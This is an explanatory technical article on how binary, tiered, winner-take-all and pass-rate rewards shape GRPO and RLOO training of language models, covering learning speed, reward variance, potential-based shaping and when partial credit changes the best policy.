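# Sparse and tiered rewards in reinforcement learning for language models, and when smoother rewards raise the performance ceiling

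## How outputs are rewarded and compared in training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a person or program gives it a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. They use it heavily for work that a program can check, such as mathematical answers or code that must pass tests.

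The reward is a number, which a developer can give only for complete success, only for the best of several attempts, or in part for attempts that got some of the way. Under the first two rules, most attempts earn nothing, and researchers call the reward sparse. Partial credit often gets learning started sooner, but experiments conflict on whether it also produces a better model in the end.

### From a score to an update

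Training runs in rounds. In each round, the algorithm takes a prompt, such as a programming problem, and samples several answers to it from the current model. The answers differ because sampling involves chance. Each complete answer is an output (many papers write "rollout" or "completion"), and the outputs for the same prompt form a group. A checker then gives each output a reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain why the model answers the same prompt several times, using the example of eight attempts at one problem. The attempts allow a comparison only if some succeed and others fail, which gives the model successes to imitate and failures to move away from.

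The adjustment that follows has a simple shape, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, puts at the centre of the whole subject:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an output, π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y given x, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how good the output was relative to the average. Training makes the output more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction changes the probability more.

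Subtracting the group's average reward lets training discourage programs that score below it. If every program in a group earned between 0.6 and 0.9, multiplying each update by the raw reward would make all of them more likely, including the worst.

Some older methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), train a second network to estimate what an average result would be. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes the average from the group instead. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

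A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Every token (word or word fragment) in the output then gets this same advantage. The full algorithm also has a clip that limits how far a single step can go and, often, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

A close relative is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to language models. It compares each output with the average of the others:

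A_i = r_i − b_i, where b_i is the mean reward of the other G − 1 outputs

Leaving the output's own reward out of b_i keeps the estimate unbiased. Subtracting a number that does not depend on the output being scored reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

Subtracting the group mean is equivalent to subtracting the leave-one-out mean, up to a constant factor. The rewards of a group add up to r_i + (G − 1)b_i, and dividing that sum by G gives μ, so r_i − μ = ((G − 1)/G)(r_i − b_i), as Bay and Yearick show. With eight outputs, the factor is 7/8, which the learning rate can absorb. The real difference between GRPO and RLOO is therefore that GRPO divides by σ. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops that division. Another, DAPO, keeps it and discards the groups in which σ is zero.

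A group is uniform when all its outputs earn the same reward. Its σ and every r_i − μ are then zero, so the group produces no update. Much of the argument over reward shapes depends on how often uniform groups occur.

### Eight programs, four rewards

Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem, and they pass 0, 0, 20, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90 percent of the problem's tests. None is correct. What the model learns from the group depends on the reward.

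A binary reward is 1 for a fully correct output and 0 for any other. All eight programs therefore earn 0, including the one that fails one test in ten and the two that pass none. Because their rewards are equal, the group provides no training signal.

Uniform groups, in which every output receives the same reward, are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G outputs is uniform under a binary reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem it solves 5 percent of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight are uniform. Across the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44 percent for groups of eight. Uniform groups were even more common in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), where only 21 of 6,000 outputs received a pass/fail reward. Some outputs that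 scored 0.92, 0.89 and 0.88 on the grading rubric received nothing. With six outputs per group, the model could have learned from at most 21 of roughly 1,000 groups.

A winner-take-all reward avoids this by giving 1 to the highest-scoring output in the group and 0 to all others. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, tested a reward of this kind on programming contests with no known best solution, where programs can be compared with each other but not judged fully correct. In the example, the 90-percent program earns 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33, so the winner gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each.

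*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the advantages GRPO assigns in a group made up of right and wrong outputs. If R outputs are right and W are wrong, each right output gets √(W/R) and each wrong output gets −√(R/W). With one right output and seven wrong ones, these are √7 ≈ 2.65 and −√(1/7) ≈ −0.38. The same formula holds whenever the rewards in a group take just two values, with the higher-reward outputs counted as right.

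In the example, training pushes the 80-percent program down exactly as hard as the programs that pass nothing, even though it is nearly as good as the winner. The winner is also still a wrong program. Winner-take-all differs from RAFT, a method that Ahmadian and colleagues use for comparison. RAFT imitates the top-ranked output and ignores the rest, whereas winner-take-all uses the rest as negative examples.

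A tiered reward has a few ordered levels. For example, a program might earn 0.5 for passing at least half the tests and 1 for passing all of them. If three programs in a group of eight earn 0.5 and five earn 0, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.29 and −0.77. Replacing 0.5 with 0.1 or 0.9 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The spacing of the tiers matters only when a group contains at least three levels. If the best of the three programs had passed every test, it would get +2.12, the two half-credit programs +0.71 and the remaining five −0.71. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages in the first group are smaller, at +0.36 for the three better programs and −0.21 for the others.

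A reward can be part tiered and part graded. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), a paper on teaching models to call software tools in several languages, uses one such reward. Calls that fail at successive checks get fixed scores of −1, −0.5 and +0.5. A call that passes all the checks gets a finer score, averaged over its arguments, that depends on whether each argument is in the right language.

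A graded reward takes many values and rises with some measure of partial success. For code, this is usually the pass-rate reward, the share of tests a program passes. In the example, the mean reward is 0.3875 and σ is about 0.33, and the advantages range from −1.19 for the programs that pass no tests to +1.57 for the best program. The table lists all the advantages, with RLOO's advantages under the pass-rate reward for comparison.

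| Tests passed | Binary | Winner-take-all | Three-tier | Pass-rate | Pass-rate with RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | +2.65 | +1.29 | +1.57 | +0.59 |
| 80% | 0 | −0.38 | +1.29 | +1.27 | +0.47 |
| 60% | 0 | −0.38 | +1.29 | +0.65 | +0.24 |
| 40% | 0 | −0.38 | −0.77 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| 20% (two programs) | 0 | −0.38 | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.21 |
| 0% (two programs) | 0 | −0.38 | −0.77 | −1.19 | −0.44 |

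The pass-rate column uses all the information in the test results, but it spreads the upward push over several programs. The 60- and 80-percent programs together get +1.92, more than the best program's +1.57. If those two share one mediocre approach and the best program uses another, the mediocre approach gains more from this round. Lin and colleagues call this problem frequency dominance. Their remedy is a top-heavy graded reward that gives 1 to the best program, between −0.5 and 0.5 to the other valid programs according to rank, and −1 to programs that do not run properly.

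Ranks can also replace scores. *ArenaRL* (2026) ranks the outputs in a tournament, spaces their rewards evenly from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst, and then applies the usual GRPO normalization. Eight outputs ranked without ties therefore always get advantages from +1.53 to −1.53, whether the gaps in quality between them are large or trivial.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Dividing by σ has side effects that differ between reward shapes, which makes experiments harder to interpret. With binary rewards and eight outputs, σ can only lie between 0.33 (one output differs from the other seven) and 0.5 (an even split), so the division never changes the scale much. With fractional rewards, σ can be tiny. If seven programs pass 50 percent of their tests and one passes 51 percent, the pass-rate reward gives +2.65 to the one and −0.38 to each of the seven, exactly the same values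 as the winner-take-all reward.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes training models to recommend items, with a reward equal to the share of surveyed people who named the item. Under GRPO, a lone hit on an item named by one person in 40 could get the same advantage as a lone hit on an item named by all 40. One run went badly wrong, and a measure of the model's drift from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model, trained with an added control on output length, was fine, so the failure is better read as a risk than as the usual outcome.

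Even with binary rewards, dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups where nearly all outputs are correct or nearly all are wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. In a group of sixteen, a lone correct output gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct output in an evenly split group. This extra weight is useful if the rare success came from good reasoning, but less so on a multiple-choice question with four options, where, as Wang and colleagues note, blind guessing would produce an average of four correct outputs in sixteen.

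A large advantage for one output does not mean a large update from its group. For binary rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that the whole update from a prompt equals σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, times the difference between the average gradient of the correct outputs and that of the incorrect ones. If that difference stays the same size, an evenly split group still produces the largest update, and a group of eight with one success moves the model about 0.66 times as far. If advantages are not divided by σ, the factor becomes σ² and the ratio falls to about 0.44.

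### Two meanings of "sparse"

A reward is sparse across outputs when few of the possible outputs earn any of it, and sparse in time when it arrives only at the end of an output rather than after each step. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, call these "spatial" and "temporal" sparsity. They model a learner that must reach a target. The reward is spatially sparse because it is high only when the learner ends up close to the target, and temporally sparse because most of it depends on the final position rather than on any single movement. They remark that earlier theory seldom distinguishes the two, although either can occur without the other. For example, giving every finished essay a mark between 1 and 100 makes the reward sparse in time but not across outputs.

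Papers on language models often blur different meanings of "sparse" and "dense." *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses "sparsity" for feedback that comes only after the whole text is finished, even though the reward model in that setting scores every text it receives. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the binary reward sparse because on hard problems no program in the group passes every test. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) applies "dense" both to a single score for how few character edits separate an output from a target sentence and to credit from a judging model for intermediate steps in a mathematical solution.

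Sparsity across outputs and sparsity in time need different fixes. Switching the eight programs from a binary to a pass-rate reward removes the sparsity across outputs, since six of the eight now earn something. The reward is still sparse in time, because the 90-percent program gets one number at the end and GRPO applies the same +1.57 to every token in it, including the line with the bug. Process rewards attempt to fix this by giving credit for separate steps within an output. Ahmadian and colleagues instead accept the late reward, arguing that if only the finished text earns anything, the whole text may as well be treated as a single action. Comparisons of binary, winner-take-all, tiered and pass-rate rewards are about sparsity across outputs.

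### Speed and ceiling

Whatever reward they use in training, researchers who work on code or mathematics mostly judge the resulting model by full correctness. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate it, Li and colleagues follow the usual practice of sampling n outputs, with n at least k, counting the c correct ones and computing

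pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k outputs drawn from the n are all wrong. If one program in eight were correct, pass@1 would be 12.5 percent and pass@4 would be 50 percent. For the eight programs of the example both are zero, however well the best of them does on its tests.

A smoother reward can raise such a score in two ways. It may bring the model sooner to a level it would have reached anyway, or it may raise the ceiling, the performance that a training method approaches as computing power grows without limit. These cannot be distinguished in a run that stops early. On one competition problem, Clay and colleagues got a model to 92 percent accuracy with step-by-step credit and only 10 percent with a binary reward, but the stalled binary-reward run might have recovered with far more samples.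 In Li and colleagues' main experiment, the pass-rate reward led early but had lost nearly all of its lead in pass@1 by the end of 768 updates. They describe this as an unchanged ceiling, but it is a score at the point where training stopped. Estimating the ceiling requires fitting a curve to the whole course of training.

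## Theory of why sparse rewards slow learning

Researchers have proved much more about how fast a model learns from a sparse reward than about how well it eventually performs. The simplest result comes from counting uniform groups, in which every response gets the same reward and which therefore produce no update.

### How often a group teaches nothing

With a binary reward and a success rate of p, a group of G outputs is uniform when all of them succeed or all of them fail:

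P(uniform group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

When every response in a group gets the same reward, the GRPO advantage is zero divided by zero. Standard implementations set it to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. These uniform groups are rarest when the model's probability of solving the problem, p, is 1/2, and they become nearly certain as p approaches 0 or 1. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this pattern to select problems of medium difficulty. If the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, about 85 percent of groups of 16 contain no correct response (0.99^16 ≈ 0.85) and so provide no learning signal.

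If a middle tier gives half credit to the 29 percent of outputs that get partway, the rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 have probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The chance that all 16 outputs in a group earn the same reward is now 0.70^16 + 0.29^16 + 0.01^16, or about 0.3 percent. Nearly every group now produces an update, even though the model is no better than before.

Lin and colleagues give the general form. If reward level z has probability p_z, a group is uniform with probability Σ p_z^G. They turn this sum into a measure of how well the feedback separates a model's outputs, which they call feedback resolution:

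H_G = −(1/(G − 1)) · log Σ p_z^G

P(uniform group) = exp(−(G − 1) · H_G)

H_G is the Rényi entropy of order G, which measures how widely probability spreads over the possible values. When G is large, it depends mainly on the probability of the most common value. In the example, the middle tier raises the resolution from 0.011 to 0.38. The second formula rearranges the first, so it adds no new predictions, but it puts binary, tiered and graded rewards on one scale.

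Lin and colleagues warn, after their own contest experiments, that a high-resolution reward is not necessarily reliable. The three-tier example shows one reason. Only 15 percent of groups contain a fully correct output, with or without the middle tier, so nearly all the groups that gain a learning signal from that tier train the model to prefer half-right outputs to worse ones. Whether this helps depends on whether half-right outputs lead to fully correct ones.

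Larger groups are also less often uniform, but they use up more outputs. With p = 0.01 and a budget of 1,024 outputs, groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 yield on average 10.1, 9.5, 7.6 and 3.7 groups that contain a success. (If p is exactly zero, no group size helps.)

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of counting in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small language models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In these puzzles a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works, so the model should switch tools after a few failures. Because they wrote all the training text, they could set how rarely the model would switch tools before reinforcement learning began. They then calculated how many groups in a run should contain at least one attempt that switched and won.

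The expected number of successful groups predicted which of 400 runs learned to switch. Runs with about 10 expected successful groups had a 10% chance of learning to switch, those with 35 had a 50% chance, and those with 80 had a 90% chance. The number of attempts predicted this less well. With 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten learned with groups of 256.

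Learning was also close to all-or-nothing. In 210 runs that varied how rare the switch was, 138 learned it for none of the nine test rules, 53 learned it for all nine and only 19 fell in between. When the switch was very rare, training made it rarer still, because the key kept earning rewards and the switch almost never did. Yet at one level of rarity where every run had failed, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four or eight times the budget, close to the predicted 15.1. The shorter runs had failed because learning was too slow, although their results looked like a hard limit. The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters.

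Evidence from more ordinary training is weaker. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its outputs fail. But a better model would fail on fewer problems whatever made it better.

### Why rare successes are expensive

A group with one success does produce an update, but a noisy one, because the success may be partly luck. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows that with a raw binary reward, the average update in any direction is at most √p times the typical size of the update from one output. At a success rate of p = 0.01, that ratio is at most 0.1. Averaging N outputs improves the ratio by a factor of √N, so it takes at least about 1/p outputs, or 100 in this case, for the signal to match the noise.

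The same factor of 1/p appears in a model of a whole training run. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe the success rate on one prompt by the equation

dp/dt = p(1 − p) · w(p) / β

Here β controls how small each update is, and w(p) is the weight the algorithm gives the prompt. RLOO uses w(p) = 1, while GRPO divides by σ, so w(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

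If the model could sample unlimited outputs for each update, rare successes would slow learning only a little. Under RLOO, reaching a 50 percent success rate would take 4.6β units of time from a start of 1 percent, and 6.9β from 0.1 percent. In practice, a model with success rate p has to sample about 1/p outputs to see one success. When Heckel and colleagues' equation accounts for this sampling, the times become about 103β and 1,005β, so a success that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to learn. Under GRPO, it takes about 3.4 times as long.

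The success rate rises to 1 in every version of this equation, so the equation can explain a delay but not a lower ceiling. It also models each prompt separately, whereas the puzzle models learned the switch for all the rules together.

Heckel and colleagues tested weights that favour hard prompts more strongly than GRPO does. With these weights, a model that started at 2.5 percent accuracy reached about 80 percent, compared with 74 percent under GRPO. The weights made no notable difference to models that started at 30 to 40 percent. These results fit the theory, although 80 and 74 percent are scores at the end of finite runs.

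### Low reward variance flattens the objective

Graded rewards seldom tie exactly, but they can differ too little for the model to learn much from them. Counting the groups in which every reward is equal does not detect this problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses it through reward variance, which is σ² taken over everything the current model might produce instead of over one group. The paper studies reward models, which are networks trained to score outputs in place of human judges.

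Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters to increase its average reward. It follows the gradient of that reward, which is the average of (r − μ) · ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's outputs, where r is an output's reward and μ is the average reward. If all the likely outputs earn nearly the same reward, r − μ is close to zero for each of them, and so is the gradient. A far better output may exist, but it barely affects the gradient if the model almost never produces it.

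Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V a thousandfold therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The proof shows that low variance shrinks the objective's higher derivatives as well as its slope, so a slope that starts nearly flat cannot steepen quickly.

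In the three-tier example, adding the middle tier raises V from 0.0099 under the binary reward to 0.058, which lowers the minimum time by a factor of about 1.8. This is only a lower bound, so the actual time could fall by more or less than this, or rise. *MMR1* (2025) gives a partial converse for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, where the expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

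A more accurate reward model can therefore make learning slower. Accuracy means the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. A model that ranks every pair correctly has perfect accuracy, but if it scores all the likely outputs between 0.500 and 0.501, its rewards have almost no variance. Another model might rank nearly every pair wrongly but score one good output far above the rest. Razin and colleagues prove that true quality can rise arbitrarily more slowly under the accurate model than under the inaccurate one. Their proof is for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible output.

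The inaccurate teacher in this proof singles out one output, like a winner-take-all reward. Sparsity is therefore not harmful in itself. The learning time under that teacher is at most proportional to 1/P, where P is the initial probability of the favoured output, so learning is fast only if the model already produces that output fairly often.

Razin and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, against several reward models, and used a large separate reward model as the measure of true quality. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The comparison covered only a handful of reward models, one of which was an artificial case with perfect accuracy and low variance. In the first couple of passes, training on some imperfect reward models improved quality more than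 training on the true reward. With longer training, however, quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect rewards and could fall, which made the true reward the better choice for a long run.

The theorem is about the unnormalized gradient of the expected reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so a narrow spread of scores doesn't necessarily make its updates small.

### When a middle tier gets in the way

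Raising the variance does not guarantee faster progress towards correct answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that partial credit can hold a model back by drawing it towards mediocre outputs.

A language model gives each option a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In the simplest setting that Shang and colleagues study, an output's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, without division by σ. If each of the example's three tiers is a single output, the mean reward is 0.155. The half-right output's logit then grows at 0.29 × (0.5 − 0.155) ≈ 0.100, and the correct output's at 0.01 × (1 − 0.155) ≈ 0.0085. The half-right output has the smaller advantage, but its logit grows about twelve times as fast because the model produces it much more often. Under a binary reward, which gives the half-right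 output 0, its logit would fall.

Shang and colleagues prove that, with partial credit, the model can settle on the mediocre output and stay there arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. Once most outputs are mediocre, the reward variance is low again and the slope is flat. If P is the best output's initial probability, escape takes at least on the order of P^(−14/13). Without partial credit, learning takes at most on the order of 1/P. The exponents are close, so the guaranteed slowdown from partial credit grows only slowly as P shrinks.

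The proof also assumes that the outputs share no features. If the mediocre and best outputs are similar, progress on one need not block progress on the other. If their features point in opposing directions, the model may never reach the best output, and partial credit then changes what the model ends up learning as well as how long it takes.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea with GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Each prompt carried two instructions about the form of the answer, such as starting with a verb. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the binary reward gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could learn only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the binary reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. Exceptions included pairs of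 unequal difficulty that the model learned quickly with partial credit and failed to learn with the binary reward. Unequal initial success rates therefore suggest that partial credit may fail, but don't reliably predict it.

### A solvable model of sparse rewards

Vastola and Rajan give exact learning times for their target-reaching learner, which makes M movements per attempt in a space of D dimensions. The reward for its final position is a bell-shaped bump centred on the target, and a narrower bump makes the reward sparser across outputs. A smaller term in the reward penalizes effort.

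The speed of learning depends on what they call the hitting probability. In the simplest case it is

p_hit = (2πw²)^(−D/2) · exp(−d²/(2w²))

where d is the distance from the learner's average endpoint to the target. The width w is the effective size of the target. It combines the width of the bump with the random variation in the learner's movements, since a learner that scatters its attempts hits the target from further away. (Strictly, p_hit is a probability density.) The average endpoint moves towards the target at a speed proportional to (d/w²) · p_hit.

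When d is less than w, the exponential factor is close to 1 and the reward is effectively dense. The error shrinks by a roughly constant fraction per unit of time, so starting further away adds little learning time. When d is well above w, the exponential factor is tiny and the learner hardly moves, so the learning time grows roughly as exp(d²/(2w²)) divided by (d/w)². By Vastola and Rajan's formula, getting to within a tenth of a width takes about 46 times as long from four widths away as from two, and about 8,700 times as long from six widths away as from four.

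Dimension has a similar effect. If the learner starts with an error of about one width in every dimension, each further dimension eventually multiplies the learning time by about four. The number of movements does not affect the time needed to reach the target. When the only reward comes at the end, there is an additional later phase in which the learner straightens its path to save effort. This phase converges exponentially fast.

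The learner can avoid the exponential delay by varying its movements more while it is far away and less as it gets closer, which keeps the hitting probability high. This is a curriculum, a schedule that matches the difficulty of a task to the learner's ability. With the best such schedule, learning time grows with the cube of the initial distance instead of exponentially. For a start six widths away, the two formulas differ by a factor of about 16,000. Learning time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

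A similar schedule can arise without anyone designing it. In a richer version of the task, the target moves between attempts, and the learner sees features that predict its position. The learner must find the right weights for those features and the right average endpoint. When the average endpoint is far off, training first moves the weights away from their correct values. This scatters the endpoints and raises the hitting probability until the average endpoint can improve. The richer task can therefore be faster to learn, even though it has more to learn. The effect is strongest when the features vary a lot, and the exponential delay returns when they hardly vary.

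*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares dense and sparse rewards in a setting where the learner takes one action per attempt. With a dense reward, learning time grows only with the logarithm of the initial error, and curricula help marginally. With a sparse reward, the learner may need a curriculum to learn at all.

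When the target is narrow, a penalty for effort can give the objective two peaks, one near the target and one where the learner does almost nothing. A learner that starts near the second peak settles there. The second peak cannot exist if the effective width exceeds about 0.38 of the distance between the target and zero effort. A good curriculum therefore starts with wide exploration and narrows it only once the learner is on the target's side. In this case sparsity changes where learning ends, which it does not do in the model without an effort penalty.

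It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. The learner's policy is linear, with separate parameters for each movement, and it cannot react to events during an attempt. Its reward is also smoother than a binary one. The bump never quite falls to zero, so a near miss earns slightly more than a wide one.

Vastola and Rajan's finding that extra time steps do little harm is the least likely to transfer to language models, because they set up their learner so that its initial endpoints are equally spread out however many movements it makes. A long answer from a language model is often correct only if every step is. If each of n steps succeeds with probability q, the whole answer succeeds with probability q^n. For q = 0.9, that is 12 percent for 20 steps and 0.5 percent for 50. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) shows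 that the learning signal also shrinks, in proportion to q^(n/2). On longer tasks, then, a smaller share of outputs earns a reward, and the reward is also sparser in time. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, learning from final outcomes alone can require a number of reward checks that grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Checking the answer after every token can ease this exponential growth.

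## Theory of when a smoother reward changes the best policy

A policy is the set of probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. The best policy under a reward is the one with the highest average reward. If two rewards share a best policy, a model may learn faster under one, but perfect training would produce the same policy under both. Some extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but partial credit for finished outputs can change it.

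### Extra rewards that cancel out

Extra rewards meant as guidance can favour the wrong behaviour. In lecture slides on the classic paper about this problem, Klassen (2016) describes a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A forward step now earns 2 points and a backward step still loses 1, so the cyclist can earn more by riding in circles for long enough than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which a simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

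The classic paper is by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Their solution, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. Moving from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With γ = 1, the cyclist gains potential by riding forward and loses the same amount by riding back, so a full circle earns nothing extra. Over a whole episode, every potential between the first state s₀ and the last state s_N appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

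shaped total = original total + Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, so if the final potential is always zero, shaping shifts every policy's average return by the same constant and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any change other than this kind of shaping or rescaling the original reward can make a worse policy optimal.

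Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that, for several standard algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. Shaping therefore changes where learning starts but not its objective.

Potential-based shaping can change the best policy if final states have nonzero potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the learner chooses the state with no original reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops solves the problem.

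For a finished program, however, that fix removes all the partial credit. The pass-rate reward equals the binary reward plus a bonus for failing programs, and the bonus acts as a final potential that never cancels. If it did cancel, every output for a prompt would earn its binary reward minus the same Φ(s₀). Subtracting the group average would then remove Φ(s₀), so GRPO would compute the same advantages as under the binary reward. Potential-based shaping can therefore only move credit between the steps within an output, not make the reward less sparse across outputs.

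Several recent papers use the theorem for that narrower purpose. *TACO* (2026), on training models to use tools, adds a reward for the change in estimated outcome between two points in an attempt. It treats the theorem as support for the design, not as a guarantee, because GRPO's normalization breaks the exact step-by-step form. *Length Value Model* (2026) contrasts a direct penalty on long answers, which changes the goal, with shaping based on predicted length, which changes only the timing of the credit. The guarantee there holds only if the predictor stays fixed during training. *HarnessMDP* (2026) warns that bonuses for particular patterns of action can change the best policy, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can do so.

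### Safe programs and risky ones

Suppose a model can follow only two policies on a programming problem. The safe policy always writes a program that passes 90 percent of the tests. The risky policy writes a perfect program half the time and a worthless one the other half.

The safe policy averages 0.9 under the pass-rate reward and 0 under the binary reward. The risky policy averages 0.5 under both. With unlimited training, the pass-rate reward would therefore produce a model that never solves the problem, while the binary reward would produce one that solves it half the time.

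A tiered reward can go either way. Let t be the reward for partial success and q the risky policy's chance of full success. The safe policy always earns t, and the risky policy earns 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, for an average of q. The safe policy is better whenever

t > q

A middle tier worth 0.5 thus favours safe partial success on every problem that the model would fully solve less than half the time. The threshold rises if the risky policy's failures sometimes reach the middle tier too. If the risky policy lands in that tier with probability m, it averages q + mt, so the safe policy is better only if t > q/(1 − m). For q = 0.3 and m = 0.4, t must exceed 0.5.

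The example depends on the model being unable to write a perfect program reliably. A perfect program earns 1 under either reward and anything else earns less, so a model that could write one every time would have the same best policy under both. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* proves a similar result for a reward that counts the intermediate results an answer has reached. This reward is not potential-based, because failed answers keep their partial credit at the end, but it has the same best policies as the binary reward if some policy reaches the goal with certainty. Real models often don't meet that condition, because the problem is too hard or the prompt leaves out something they need.

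GRPO complicates the tier rule because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In a group of two with one safe and one risky program, the program with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, whatever t is. The safe program therefore has the higher average advantage if q is below one half. In large groups, the standard deviation varies little between groups, so the rule t > q holds approximately.

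### How far apart the tiers must be

In classical reinforcement learning, where an agent moves through many states and collects a reward in each, ranking the tiers correctly does not guarantee that the reward-maximizing policy is a good one. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) tested 1,000 random reward functions on a small grid with a goal, some lava and ordinary squares. Every function ranked the goal above ordinary squares and ordinary squares above lava. For 90.5 percent of them, another policy dominated the reward-maximizing one, meaning that it did at least as well both at reaching the goal early and at avoiding the lava, and better on at least one of the two.

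One such reward gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for each step on an ordinary square and 0 for the goal. With γ = 0.9, wandering forever costs 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9 points, so falling into the lava for −1 is a cheap way out. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues require

r_lava < r_ordinary / (1 − γ) < r_goal

With more than three tiers, the best policy is one that no other policy dominates if all rewards are at or below zero and r_i < r_{i+1}/(1 − γ) for each pair of neighbouring tiers. For γ = 0.9, this makes each penalty more than ten times the one above it. For example, six tiers could have rewards of 0, −1, −11, −111, −1,111 and −11,111.

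These rewards also sped up learning in the experiments, and adding more tiers usually sped it up further. But in one maze, more than five tiers slowed learning, probably because rescaling the rewards to lie between −1 and 0 had made the upper tiers almost identical. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy but does not guarantee faster learning. In one test, shaping with the same tiers was orders of magnitude slower than a plain penalty per step, because the learner's initial estimates no longer led it to try new actions.

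The spacing rule does not apply when the model receives a single reward for a finished output. The model cannot collect the middle-tier reward t repeatedly, so for any t between 0 and 1, a policy with more full successes and fewer total failures has a higher expected reward. The risky policy has more full successes but also more total failures, so which policy has the higher expected reward depends on t.

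### Rewards with a fixed total

A winner-take-all reward gives 1 to one response in each group and 0 to the rest, so the average reward in a group of eight is always 1/8. If rewards are spaced evenly by rank from 1 to 0, the average is always 1/2. Neither average changes no matter how much the model improves, so progress has to be measured another way, such as by accuracy on separate problems.

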